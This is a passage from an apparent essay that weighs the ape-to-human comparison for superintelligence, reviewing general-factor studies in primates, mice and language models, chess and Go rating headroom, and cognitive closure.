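To rank species, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, searched decades of literature for experiments that gave the same problem to several kinds of non-human primate. They found 30 procedures of nine types, covering 24 genera. (A genus is a group of closely related species. Chimpanzees and bonobos form one and gorillas another.) In one procedure the animals had to work food off a bent wire, and in another they had to sort nine objects into three jars.

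Deaner and colleagues used only how the genera ranked on each procedure. Their statistical model gave every genus a single score for overall ability, plus adjustments for types of problem at which it might be unusually good or bad. The adjustments added nothing. The single score correctly predicted which genus would do better in 194 of 229 pairwise comparisons, or 85%, where guessing would get about half. Great apes scored higher than gibbons, monkeys and lemurs.

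This is good evidence that primates can be put in a rough order, though the 85% figure overstates how well the model predicts, because the comparisons it predicted were the same ones that had produced the scores. Some samples were also tiny, and the only great apes in one memory study were one orangutan, one chimpanzee and one gorilla. Still, when Deaner and colleagues counted each animal only once, the model did slightly better, so a few gifted individuals are unlikely to account for the result. All the problems relied on sight and none involved dealing with other animals, so the order might be different in a test that used smell.

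Deaner and colleagues do not think their result supports ranking animals on one scale of intelligence, an idea they call "flawed". They allow that great apes may have several separate abilities that happened to evolve together. Their result is also limited because finishing orders, like the Mohs scale, show rank but not the distance between ranks. A genus that won every contest would get a high score, but how high would depend largely on the model's starting assumptions. So even if the study had included humans, it could have ranked them first without showing whether they were far ahead.

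In 2011 Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland counted published reports of primates innovating, using tools, learning from others, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another. *The evolution of general intelligence*, a 2017 review by Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, reports that one component explained 65% of the variance across 62 species. This implies an average correlation of about 0.56 among the five measures. Species that scored well on this component also tended to have large brains and to rank high in the laboratory experiments that Deaner and colleagues had collected. The agreement between field reports and laboratory tests is the strongest evidence that some general difference separates primate species, since the two methods have different weaknesses.

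The field reports are very lopsided, however. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* notes that in an earlier version of these data, three genera supplied 96% of the recorded cases of tool use: chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys. The imbalance remained after researchers corrected for how much each genus had been studied. Any correlation between tool use and another measure therefore depends heavily on those three genera's scores. *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G* (Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis, 2014) reports a similar component that explained 62% of the variance, but it reanalyses much of the same data, so its result is not independent support.

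Burkart and colleagues also warn that a more varied sample gives a higher percentage. Suppose two abilities are uncorrelated within each of two equally large groups, but one group is four standard deviations ahead on both. The correlation across the pooled groups is then 0.8. A sample that runs from lemurs to chimpanzees is a bit like this. So although the 65% found across primates is higher than the percentages usually found within species, it isn't evidence that general ability is more important between species than within them.

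### Differences between individual animals

The evidence for a general ability within a great ape species is contradictory. A 2010 reanalysis of the 2007 battery that compared chimpanzees with small children found no general factor in the chimpanzees. In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 of the battery's tasks to 99 chimpanzees and did find one. About half the variation in it was heritable, and the result held up when 86 of the animals took the tests again two years later.

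The 2010 team sorted the tasks into domains beforehand, while Hopkins and colleagues derived the groupings from the correlations. The 2010 team also found no general factor in the children, although psychologists have repeatedly found one in human samples. This may be partly because human test batteries seldom include social tasks, but the result still suggests that the 2007 battery is poorly suited to detecting a general factor. The tasks' correlations with the factor that Hopkins and colleagues found also varied widely, from 0.05 to 0.61, so at least one task was practically unrelated to it.

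*A Modular Mind?* tested the idea on individuals from seven primate species together and found no general factor either. Burkart and colleagues reply that scores from individual animals are noisy, and that species of similar general ability will differ mainly in their specialised abilities. Both points are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis rather hard to refute. The review also concedes that, with samples this small, nobody can tell whether the factor is absent or the study was too weak to detect it.

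The evidence is stronger for mice, which are cheaper to test in large numbers. A single component usually explains 30 to 40% of the variance in their test scores. A mouse's score on this component also predicts how well it will do on separate tests of reasoning, and rises when researchers train its working memory. Differences in fearfulness or physical fitness do not explain the component.

The meta-analysis *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* by Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) seems to point the other way. Across 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures in animals, the average was only 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). Squaring the average gives 0.034, so an animal's score on one test accounts for about 3% of the variation on another. Poirier and colleagues call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

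Yet the two sets of results hardly conflict. If a battery has six tests with an average correlation of 0.185, the formula above gives a first component that explains (1 + 5 × 0.185)/6, or 32%, of the variance, which is a typical result for mice. With six unrelated tests, it would explain 17%. Two studies of the same animals could therefore report a factor that explains a third of the variance in one case and weak correlations in the other. The first factor in human batteries explains about 40%. For a battery of ten tests, that implies an average correlation of 0.33, nearly twice the figure for animals.

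Burkart and colleagues conclude that rodents and primates probably have general intelligence alongside specialised skills. In one of the critical replies published with their review, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, Arden and Zietsch (2017) questioned the ranking of species and asked what the review meant by general intelligence. Thomson's 100 small abilities show why the objection in their title is sound. Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina pointed out that "general" could refer to flexible behaviour, learning or reasoning, and that these do not always occur together. In grackles and New Caledonian crows, for instance, flexibility varies independently of problem-solving skill.

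Even if two species both have a general factor, it may not reflect the same thing in each. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions the possibility that other animals solve the tasks in test batteries mainly by learning associations, whereas people are more likely to look for a rule. A mouse and a student could then each score high on their own species' factor for unrelated reasons.

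### Language models as test-takers

Factor analysis suits language models much better than apes because hundreds of models take the same tests. An early attempt, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), covered 29 models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), it found three related abilities instead of one: comprehension, reasoning and text prediction. Soon afterwards, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. They thought "achievement" was a better name for it than "intelligence" because the tests mostly rewarded knowledge the models had already acquired.

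Later analyses have found an even more dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks. The researchers saw this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems and graduate-level science. One component explained 90% of the variance in scores, far more than in any of the animal studies. Krakauer then compared models from different periods on four benchmarks. The component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024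 on, by which time developers had begun to train models to reason at length before answering. The newer models had improved more in mathematics and science than in general knowledge.

The title of Krakauer's paper emphasizes this fall, but the 64% figure comes from only four models, so one unusual model could change it substantially. The much larger sample of 156 models shows no sign that the general factor has broken up.

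Krakauer also subtracted the general component and examined what was left. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, which Krakauer interprets as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. Much of this negative correlation comes from the subtraction itself. Removing what five tests have in common leaves remainders that nearly cancel out for each model, which forces the average correlation between them to about −1/4. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated (0.59), while school arithmetic and graduate science were strongly negatively correlated (−0.80). So there is probably some specialisation, but only within the remaining 10% of the variance.

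The research group Epoch AI publishes a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch assigns every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, choosing the values that bring 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))) closest to the actual scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. If s is 1, a model two units more capable should get 88%. Epoch can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take. However, the formula allows only one kind of capability, so the index assumes a general factor and cannot be evidence for one.

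### Why the scores of AI models rise together

A general factor can appear in data without a general ability behind it. In a sample of cars built between 1920 and 2020, for example, top speed, comfort and safety would all correlate strongly, because engineers improved all three over the century. That correlation would not mean that good brakes and soft seats come from one underlying property.

AI models have improved in the same way, and far faster. Newer models are generally trained with more computing power and data, so they do better on nearly everything. According to Krakauer, release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in models' scores, depending on the benchmark. To remove this trend, Krakauer compared each model's score with the score predicted from its release date. Models that did better than predicted on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others. The average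 correlation between benchmarks was 0.71, and the main component explained 77% of the variance, down from 90% before the adjustment.

Time is therefore only part of the explanation. But correcting for release dates does not remove the effect of computing power, because companies often release a large model and a small, cheap one in the same month, and the large one is usually better at most things. In the 2023 analysis of 29 models, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Ilić and Gignac found that their general factor also increased with size, although the gains shrank as models grew.

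Most models also learn from much the same text, and their developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at. A company that works on mathematics, programming and science all at once will improve its model in all three, even if nothing learned in one subject helps with another. It is hard to distinguish these separate gains from a general ability using benchmark scores alone. A better test would be to train a model on one subject and measure how much it improves in the others.

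Whether a single ability lies behind the others may not matter much for forecasting. If more computing power improves many abilities together, an index based on a few of them will predict the rest fairly well. The prediction becomes less reliable when developers change their methods. The reasoning models are a small example, because anyone estimating their general knowledge from their results in mathematics would have guessed too high.

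### An uneven profile

In February 2026 Chilson and Schwitzgebel listed several things that AI systems did badly by human standards. Chatbots had trouble with counting, AI systems could not reliably interpret everyday visual scenes, and machines lacked human manual dexterity. Image-recognition programs also misidentified slightly altered pictures.

Some of these weaknesses are easier for developers to get around than others. A language model that miscounts the letters in a word can write and run a few lines of code that count them correctly. Poor dexterity is harder to get around because dexterity depends on motors and touch sensors as well as software. Lists of weaknesses also go out of date quickly. Krakauer points out that benchmarks for language models last only months before the best models get nearly everything right, so a weakness in one generation of models is poor evidence that the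 next will have it.

Some of the weaknesses may also be due more to the test than to the machine. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, argues that people judge other minds against a flattering picture of their own. For example, critics say that a child can learn what a toy is from a single example, while a program needs thousands. But a child who plays with a toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and the brain may replay the experience during sleep, so Buckner thinks it would be fairer to count this as tens of thousands of examples. The comparison was also uneven for altered pictures, because the programs had to choose a label from a fixed list. When people had to choose from a list too, they could often guess which label a program had given to a picture that looked meaningless. Critics of ape research make the same kind of complaint about cage mesh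 and unfamiliar experimenters.

AI systems can have uneven abilities and still show a strong general factor, because correlations depend on the differences between systems, not on how good the systems are. Suppose three systems score 80, 90 and 100 in mathematics and 4, 5 and 6 in dexterity. The correlation is perfect, and a single factor explains all of the variance, yet all three systems are very good at mathematics and very poor at dexterity. A finding that one factor explains 90% of the variance therefore means that the better systems are better at most of the things tested, but not that any system is good at all of them or that the weakest ability will catch up.

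### From one family of minds to another

On the scale that Krakauer made from the five benchmarks, 0 is the weakest model in the sample, Llama 2 70B Chat, and 100 is the level of the best two, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. GPT-4 gets 58. The scale is a sensible way to compare language models with each other, but it doesn't work for comparing them with animals or people. A chimpanzee would score below zero only because it cannot read the questions. A good carpenter who left school at sixteen would do badly in graduate science and programming, and might well score below GPT-4, because the scale doesn't measure practical skills such as carpentry.

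Besides the benchmarks being too bookish, there is a problem with factor analysis itself. It depends on variation, so any task on which all the test-takers get the same score drops out. Intelligence tests for adults leave out following a simple conversation, since nearly everyone can do it. Deaner and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which primate genera were known to differ, which ruled out speech, because no non-human primate can talk. Similarly, a task that every language model fails, or that every one does easily, does not help to rank them. Factor analysis is therefore most likely to miss the abilities that a whole family of minds has or lacks, which are the ones we would most need to know about when comparing it with another family.

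The evidence supports some ranking. Great apes do better than other non-human primates on a wide range of problems, and the best language models do better than weaker ones on nearly every exam. A single index is a useful summary within either group, but that gives us little reason to trust one that covers both. A line from chimpanzees through humans to a future AI joins a scale made for primates to one made for language models. The two scales are supposed to meet at humans, but neither Deaner and colleagues nor Krakauer had any humans in their data.

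## Whether an equally large gap could open above humans

Almost everyone now accepts that machines can beat people at some things. Premise 4 is the much stronger claim that some possible mind could be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, at least in the abilities that confer power. Whether that is true depends on headroom, which is how far performance can rise above that of the best humans before it reaches physical, mathematical or practical limits. A task can have both a lot of headroom and a wide human range, which is the gap between a weak human performer and the best one, although people often try to judge headroom from that range.

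### Why there may be room above humans

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably not the cleverest possible species, and may be closer to the stupidest one capable of starting a technological civilisation. The first species intelligent enough to start one is likely to have been only just intelligent enough. Technology took off within a few hundred generations of the start of farming, too fast for evolution to build much better brains. But brains of modern size existed for some 300,000 years before anyone farmed, so humans may have been comfortably more intelligent than they needed to be. Even so, that gives no reason to think they had reached the upper limit of intelligence. A bigger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, and neither constraint applies to a computer.

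Human brains are also poorly suited to science. On Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky writes that evolution fitted people for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and compares Einstein's physics to the fastest car made out of Jello. Multiplying two three-digit numbers in one's head takes full concentration and trillions of synapses. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives the example of a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. To do her homework, she builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, and it is extremely slow. People who do arithmetic or play chess may be using their brains in much the same way.

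Some tasks seem to be beyond people. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, points out that AI programs can predict someone's age, sex and smoking status from an image of the retina. He also quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in which an infant's optic nerve is cut and its million fibres are reconnected in a random order. The brain would receive the same information as before, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Yampolskiy concludes that any general AI would already be a superintelligence. This follows only because he defines general AI as able to learn anything any other agent can learn, and defining such a system doesn't show that anyone could build it.

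Machines have a large speed advantage. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor performs billions of steps in that time. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argues that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a good objection to relying on speed alone, but it is weaker when the mind being sped up can already do science.

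The benefit of thinking faster depends on how often the thinker has to wait. Suppose researchers spend a share f of their time waiting for experiments, and their thinking then becomes s times faster. Their work speeds up by a factor of 1/(f + (1 − f)/s). In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster and guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster, which corresponds to an f of about 2%. If f were 10%, progress would be about ten times faster, and if it were 50%, only about twice as fast. Kelly thinks waiting matters a great deal. Nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism, and he writes that even physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. Both could be right, since programming involves much less waiting than biology.

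Copying may matter more than speed. Every child has to learn to read from scratch, but a machine's owner can copy everything it has learned onto another machine. The copies might also pool their knowledge better than people do. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a single chess game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign of how inefficiently human brains combine when they can communicate only through speech and writing. The crowd chose its moves by vote, which may partly explain why it lost. But humans gained their power over apes by accumulating shared knowledge, so a machine that was much better at sharing would have an advantage in the ability that mattered most.

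### Tyson's two per cent

The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson uses the gap between chimpanzees and humans to argue that minds far beyond ours are possible. According to SuperSummary's *Take Me to Your Leader*, a guide to his 2026 book of that name, he notes that humans consider themselves vastly superior to chimpanzees, though their DNA differs by roughly 2%. He then asks what an extraterrestrial species 2% beyond humans would be like, and answers that its toddlers would surpass our greatest minds. An earlier version, from a popular video recounted in StarTalk's *Neil Tyson Explores the World of Primates* (2017), used a difference of 1%. There he also suggested that the gap between humans and chimpanzees might not be as great as we tell ourselves.

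The cognitive gap between two species depends on which genes differ, rather than on the percentage of DNA that differs. Chimpanzees and gorillas differ from each other in more of their DNA than chimpanzees and humans do, yet neither ape is far more intelligent than the other. Nearly all 2% changes to a species' DNA would either leave intelligence unchanged or damage it.

Tyson's comparison with toddlers is better supported. Kanzi, the bonobo who did best with spoken English, did about as well as a two-year-old girl, so a human toddler is a fair match for an exceptional ape at some things. Evolution also got from an ape's mind to a human one with modest changes, which shows that ape minds had a lot of room for improvement. This is weaker evidence that human minds do too, because evolution may have already made the easy improvements.

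### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky thinks the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is tiny. He points to the brain parts that everyone shares, and he also argues from genetics. If a new mental ability needed ten genes working together, and half the population carried each one, only one person in 1,024 (2 to the power of 10) would have all ten. The ability would rarely appear, so evolution would have little chance to favour it. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species before it can evolve much further, so Einstein can't have had a mental organ that other people lack.

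This is a good argument about design, but people's performance varies a great deal. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by William Shockley in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, about a third of the entrants scored nothing while someone scored 100. Both examples compare people who had already chosen the field. AI Impacts grants that nobody knows how much of the difference comes from ability and how much from training or other skills.

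Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains how similar designs can perform so differently. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix, while an enthusiast's home-made car that does almost two miles an hour needs two centuries of engineering. The enthusiast would therefore be wrong to expect to catch up with the fast cars soon just because the slow ones resemble them. In the same way, many differences between people may come from harmful mutations in a design that everyone shares. Grace adds that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, yet nobody concludes that a machine which performs no better than a dead brain will soon outperform living people.

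The most intelligent person so far may also be far below the limit of what human genes allow. Slate Star Codex mentions a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could in theory produce people 100 standard deviations above the average in intelligence. A toy model gives the same figure. If 10,000 coins stand for gene variants that each slightly raise or lower ability, the average is 5,000 heads with a standard deviation of 50, so a person with all 10,000 heads would be 5,000/50 = 100 standard deviations above the average. Nobody has come close, because getting that many heads by chance is so unlikely. Real genes interact, and a person with every favourable variant might not be viable, so I would not treat the number as a forecast.

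Slate Star Codex supposes that the range of human intelligence really is wide. On its imaginary "Zoological IQ" scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A developer who took five years to reach chimpanzee level would need another 45 at the same pace to reach Einstein's, which would give people plenty of warning. But if evolution got from 20 to 200 so quickly, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design works, much as a bigger hydrogen bomb mainly needs more hydrogen. A wide human range therefore makes the speed of AI progress less worrying, but it also suggests that AI could eventually far surpass humans.

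### A test with chess

Chess is one of the few skills with a scale that covers beginners, champions and machines. Vinding uses it to test Yudkowsky's diagram. The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. For a player rated D points below the opponent, the expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a deficit of 700 points, 10^(700/400) is about 56, so the expected score is 1/57, or 1.7%. In 100 games, the weaker player might manage three or four draws and no wins.

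Vinding puts an early beginner's chess rating at 300 and the highest human rating, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, at 2,882. Estimates for the best possible play are around 3,600. The same rating formula applies to Go, where *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts the program AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best humans.

| Gap | Rating points | Weaker side's expected score |
|---|---|---|
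| Chess: beginner to Carlsen | 2,582 | about 1 in 3 million |
| Chess: Carlsen to the best engine of July 2020 | 676 | 2.0% |
| Chess: Carlsen to the estimated ceiling | 718 | 1.6% |
| Go: best humans to AlphaGo Zero | over 1,500 | less than 0.02% |

In chess, the human range is more than three times as wide as the space above it, the opposite of what Yudkowsky's diagram suggests. If the range starts at a rating of 800, which some lists give for beginners, it is still almost three times as wide.

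The estimated ceiling on chess ratings is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports no known upper bound on chess performance and gives the best engine a rating of 3,558 in July 2020. By the mid-2020s, the testing group CCRL rated the strongest engines slightly above 3,600. Either the ceiling is higher than the estimate or the rating scales differ. A difference in scales is quite possible because engines now get their ratings almost entirely from games against each other.

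Draws also shrink rating differences at the top of the scale. If a perfect player beat an engine five times in 100 games and drew the other 95, the engine would score 47.5%, and the formula would put it only 17 points behind. The perfect player might understand chess far more deeply but, under the rules of the game, could rarely turn that understanding into wins. When AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo Zero, beat the champion engine Stockfish in 2017 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, the result corresponded to a lead of 100 points. Modern Go rules practically eliminate draws, and a program opened a lead over humans in Go twice as large as the whole estimated headroom in chess. There is also no reason to think that AlphaGo Zero played perfectly.

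Much of the range at the bottom of the scale comes from practice. Carlsen was once a beginner with the same brain design, so the 2,582 points partly reflect thousands of hours of study. No chimpanzee has a rating. Chess therefore can't show how the gap between apes and humans compares with the room for improvement above humans, the comparison premise 4 is about.

Vinding is right that chess refutes any general claim that the human range is tiny. But his figures also show that a comparatively small gap above the best humans can be decisive. Carlsen would lose almost every game to a player rated 700 points higher, even though the gap between him and a beginner is much larger.

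The pieces and rules of chess also never change, and both players can see the whole board. In science or business, a more capable competitor can invent a new tool or find a new source of money, and nobody has an estimate of how well anyone could possibly do.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

Chess programs took 49 years to pass through the human range. AI Impacts dates the first program at beginner level to 1957 and the first with a higher rating than any human to 2006. A narrow range should have taken less time. Nor was there a sudden jump near the end. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the best program of 1984 a rating of 1,631. Ratings rose by about 58 points a year from then until 2006, when they reached 2,902, and by about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. Progress therefore slowed only slightly after programs passed the best human. Chess supports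 Vinding and Grace's view that the human range is wide, and Yudkowsky's view that the best human does not mark a limit.

Go has a similar history. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and reached the top human level in 2017, so crossing the human range took at least 30 years. Progress was much faster near the end. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1.

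Silver and his colleagues report in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero then went from random moves to a superhuman level in a couple of days, after about five million games against itself. After three hours it greedily captured stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of territory and influence. According to Google DeepMind (2017), after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, and after 40 days it outplayed the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player.

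Yudkowsky treats this as proof that the best human performance is no guide to what is possible, and for Go he is plainly right. The three days are less convincing as evidence that the human range is narrow, because they measure only how fast a finished design learned, and people took 30 years to find such a design. After three hours AlphaGo Zero still played weakly, but nearly all the engineering was already done, as with one of Grace's rocket cars at low speed.

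Checkers programs could challenge respectable amateurs in 1952, but it took until 1994 for one to beat one of the two highest-rated players in history. This slow progress also suggests that human ability spans a wide range. Checkers is the best example of a task that leaves little room to improve on the best humans. Researchers solved the game in 2007, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and the best human players could already draw most of their games.

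Mathematics looks different. In 2021 OpenAI researchers tested versions of the language model GPT-3 on primary-school word problems, and the best version solved only a little over half. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

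In about five years, AI went from struggling with schoolwork to settling questions that the best mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. This is the strongest example in support of Yudkowsky's picture, and unlike chess, mathematics is one of the abilities behind technology. The starting date is debatable, however, because Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT could already solve some algebra problems written in simple English in 1964. Counting from then, the crossing took more than 60 years. Spending on AI also grew enormously after 2021, so the amount of effort differed greatly from year to year. Whether people can follow the new proofs is a separate question, but it is no longer tenable that mathematical ability stops at the human maximum.

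### Whether the limit could be close

Kelly wrote his essay in April 2017, six months before AlphaGo Zero appeared. He notes that temperature, space and speed all seem to be finite, and infers that intelligence is finite too. He asks what evidence there is that "the limit is not us", or that it is not just a short distance above us.

There is now plenty of evidence that machines can exceed humans at individual skills. Kelly could accept all of it, since he already granted that machines exceed us in certain dimensions. His doubt is about how far each dimension extends. But even if each one has a limit, that limit could be far above human ability. Yudkowsky compares this to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but would still kill anyone standing nearby. It would also be a strange coincidence if evolution, working with cells and a limited food supply, had stopped right at the maximum.

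Walsh takes a more moderate position than Kelly. He expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, and argued only against runaway improvement. He saw no reason to think that humans are near the limit of intelligence, or that the limit is far beyond them. In his example of diminishing returns, each generation of a system improves by half as much as the last, so a system that starts at 1 and first gains 0.5 approaches 2 but never reaches it. This would rule out runaway improvement, but not necessarily a gap like the one between apes and humans, because the human brain has only two or three times as much tissue as a chimpanzee's.

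Some problems would remain hard for any mind. If the work needed to solve a problem doubles with every item added to it, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items, because 2 to the power of 20 is about a million. A superintelligence would face the same kind of limit when planning the perfect delivery route or predicting the weather months ahead. But people rarely need perfect solutions, and a superintelligence competing with them would only have to find better solutions than they do.

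### Steps from zero to one

Vinding's main objection would stand even if machines had a great deal of room to improve on human abilities. He argues that humans differ from chimpanzees by steps from zero to one, each of which can happen only once.

One of these steps was symbolic language, which made science possible. Chimpanzees have no physics, while humans can predict the motion of the planets very accurately. A more capable mind could improve these predictions slightly, but that would be a much smaller advance than developing physics in the first place. People have also discovered evolution by natural selection and worked out the broad history of life on Earth, which "can only be done once". Further discoveries might be important, but Vinding expects them to matter less than the change from having no theories to having the current ones.

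The other step was cumulative technology. Other animals use sticks and stones, but only humans keep improving on what their ancestors made. Humans went from having no external memory to having libraries and hard disks, and from using only the energy in their food to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A superintelligence could store more information and harvest more energy, but humanity already does more of both every year.

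The objection is right that humans would already have writing and the scientific method when they met such a machine, so it could not be the first to discover either. The ape comparison tends to hide this. But "zero" is an exaggeration. Bonobos combine a few calls, and chimpanzees seem to pass on some complex techniques, so the human lead grew out of abilities that other apes have to a small degree. If a difference in degree once grew into what looks like a difference in kind, that might happen again.

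Vinding's examples also come from the parts of science where the least remains to be done. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to within seconds, but doctors still cannot stop Alzheimer's disease, and nobody can reliably forecast a war or a stock market crash. Those areas have far more room for improvement, and they have more to do with power than predicting the orbit of Mars does.

Defenders of the comparison also reply that we can't list thresholds we have not crossed. No chimpanzee could have named language as what it lacked. We would probably be unable to describe a further threshold whether or not one existed, so our failure to name one is hardly evidence either way. This reply defends premise 4 against Vinding's objection but doesn't support the premise. The physicist David Deutsch's idea that human thought is already universal gives a reason to think no further threshold exists, though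 it mainly concerns what people could understand.

A larger working memory is one plausible way for another threshold to appear. An animal needs to hold four items in memory to see that ABAB repeats. Similarly, people may be missing patterns in biology or economics that a mind able to hold thousands of items at once would notice. People can partly make up for this with notes and computers, so they could still find such patterns, though perhaps much later than such a mind would.

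Even without a new threshold, a large enough difference in quantity could have the same practical effect. Yudkowsky points out that someone from 1517 who saw the design for an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects temperature. Yet people in 1517 already had language, books and cumulative technology, and had taken every step on Vinding's list.

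Tasmania is a grimmer example. British settlers arrived in 1803, and within about thirty years colonial officials had moved most of the surviving Tasmanians to a smaller island. Both peoples had the same brains, and both had language and techniques built up over generations. More technology and far greater numbers, along with violence and disease, were enough for the British to take control of the Tasmanians' future. The Tasmanians could understand that the settlers wanted their land. Differences of quantity can therefore make a group lose control of its future, as gorillas have, even when it understands what is happening. This weaker version of premise 4 is much easier to defend than a second leap from zero to one.

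## Whether humans could understand a far more capable mind

When people conclude from the ape comparison that humans could not understand a mind far above their own, "understand" can refer to at least four abilities, and someone can have one without the others. They include predicting what the mind will do, following its reasons once it explains them, checking whether its results are right, and grasping what sort of thing it is and what it cannot do. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, but can often follow the reason for a move after an explanation, can see that the final position is checkmate, and knows from the start that the grandmaster wants to win and has to obey the rules.

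Great apes can predict what people will do, a little. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed apes films in which a person came back to look for an object that someone else had moved while they were away. The apes tended to look towards the place where the person would wrongly expect to find it. In 2012 staff of the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund in Rwanda saw young mountain gorillas take apart poachers' snares, days after a snare had killed a member of their group.

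Those gorillas had apparently worked out what a bent branch and a noose can do, but no gorilla could learn what the poachers' catch would sell for or why rangers patrol the park. Apes lack the language to follow an explanation of such things. They can check a person's work only if it produces something they can eat or use, and nothing suggests that they have any idea what human minds in general can and cannot do.

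### Minds closed to some ideas

Some thinkers expect humans to have similar blind spots. The philosopher Colin McGinn uses the term "cognitive closure" for a mind's inherent inability to form the concepts needed to understand something. A monkey may grasp ideas that a rat cannot, and a human may grasp ideas that a monkey cannot. McGinn argued in 1989 that humans are cognitively closed to the link between the brain and consciousness. He reasoned that we observe consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, and he saw no other source for a concept that would connect them.

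The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. He points out that rats can learn complicated mazes, but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered fork. He thinks the built-in biases that help a brain learn some things make it bad at learning others. Children learn a language from rather little evidence because their brains favour certain kinds of grammar, but biases like these may also prevent humans from reaching some true scientific theories.

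It would be surprising if the human brain were the only one without such limits. But people can state the puzzle of consciousness and say what a solution would have to explain, whereas a rat in the prime-number maze does not know there is a pattern to find. McGinn can rightly reply that being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to answer it, but people have a poor record of identifying the questions that nobody will ever answer. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that we could never learn what stars are made of, and about 25 years later Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to find out from starlight.

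The physicist David Wolpert is more interested in questions we can't even ask. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, has no concept of a question, and Wolpert (2022) wonders whether something could be equally far beyond our imagination. He thinks people overrate language, which he calls "horribly limited", and suspects that mathematics has similar limits because we write it, like language, in finite strings of symbols. The success of mathematics in physics doesn't reassure him much, because we might never notice the parts of reality it fails to describe.

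Wolpert also considers hierarchies of computing power. Mathematicians have defined hypothetical machines that can do what no ordinary computer can, such as determining whether any given program will ever stop. A mind with that kind of power would be of a higher order than ours. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) gives a physical reason to doubt that one could exist. As far as anyone knows, every physical process obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can simulate any such process, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although it may take vastly longer. So a superintelligence could compute faster than our machines, but it could not compute anything beyond them in principle.

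Wolpert could answer that quantum mechanics is the work of limited human minds. Nobody can refute this, but he could say the same of any discovery in physics, so it gives us no reason to expect one kind of future mind over another.

### Predicting a better player

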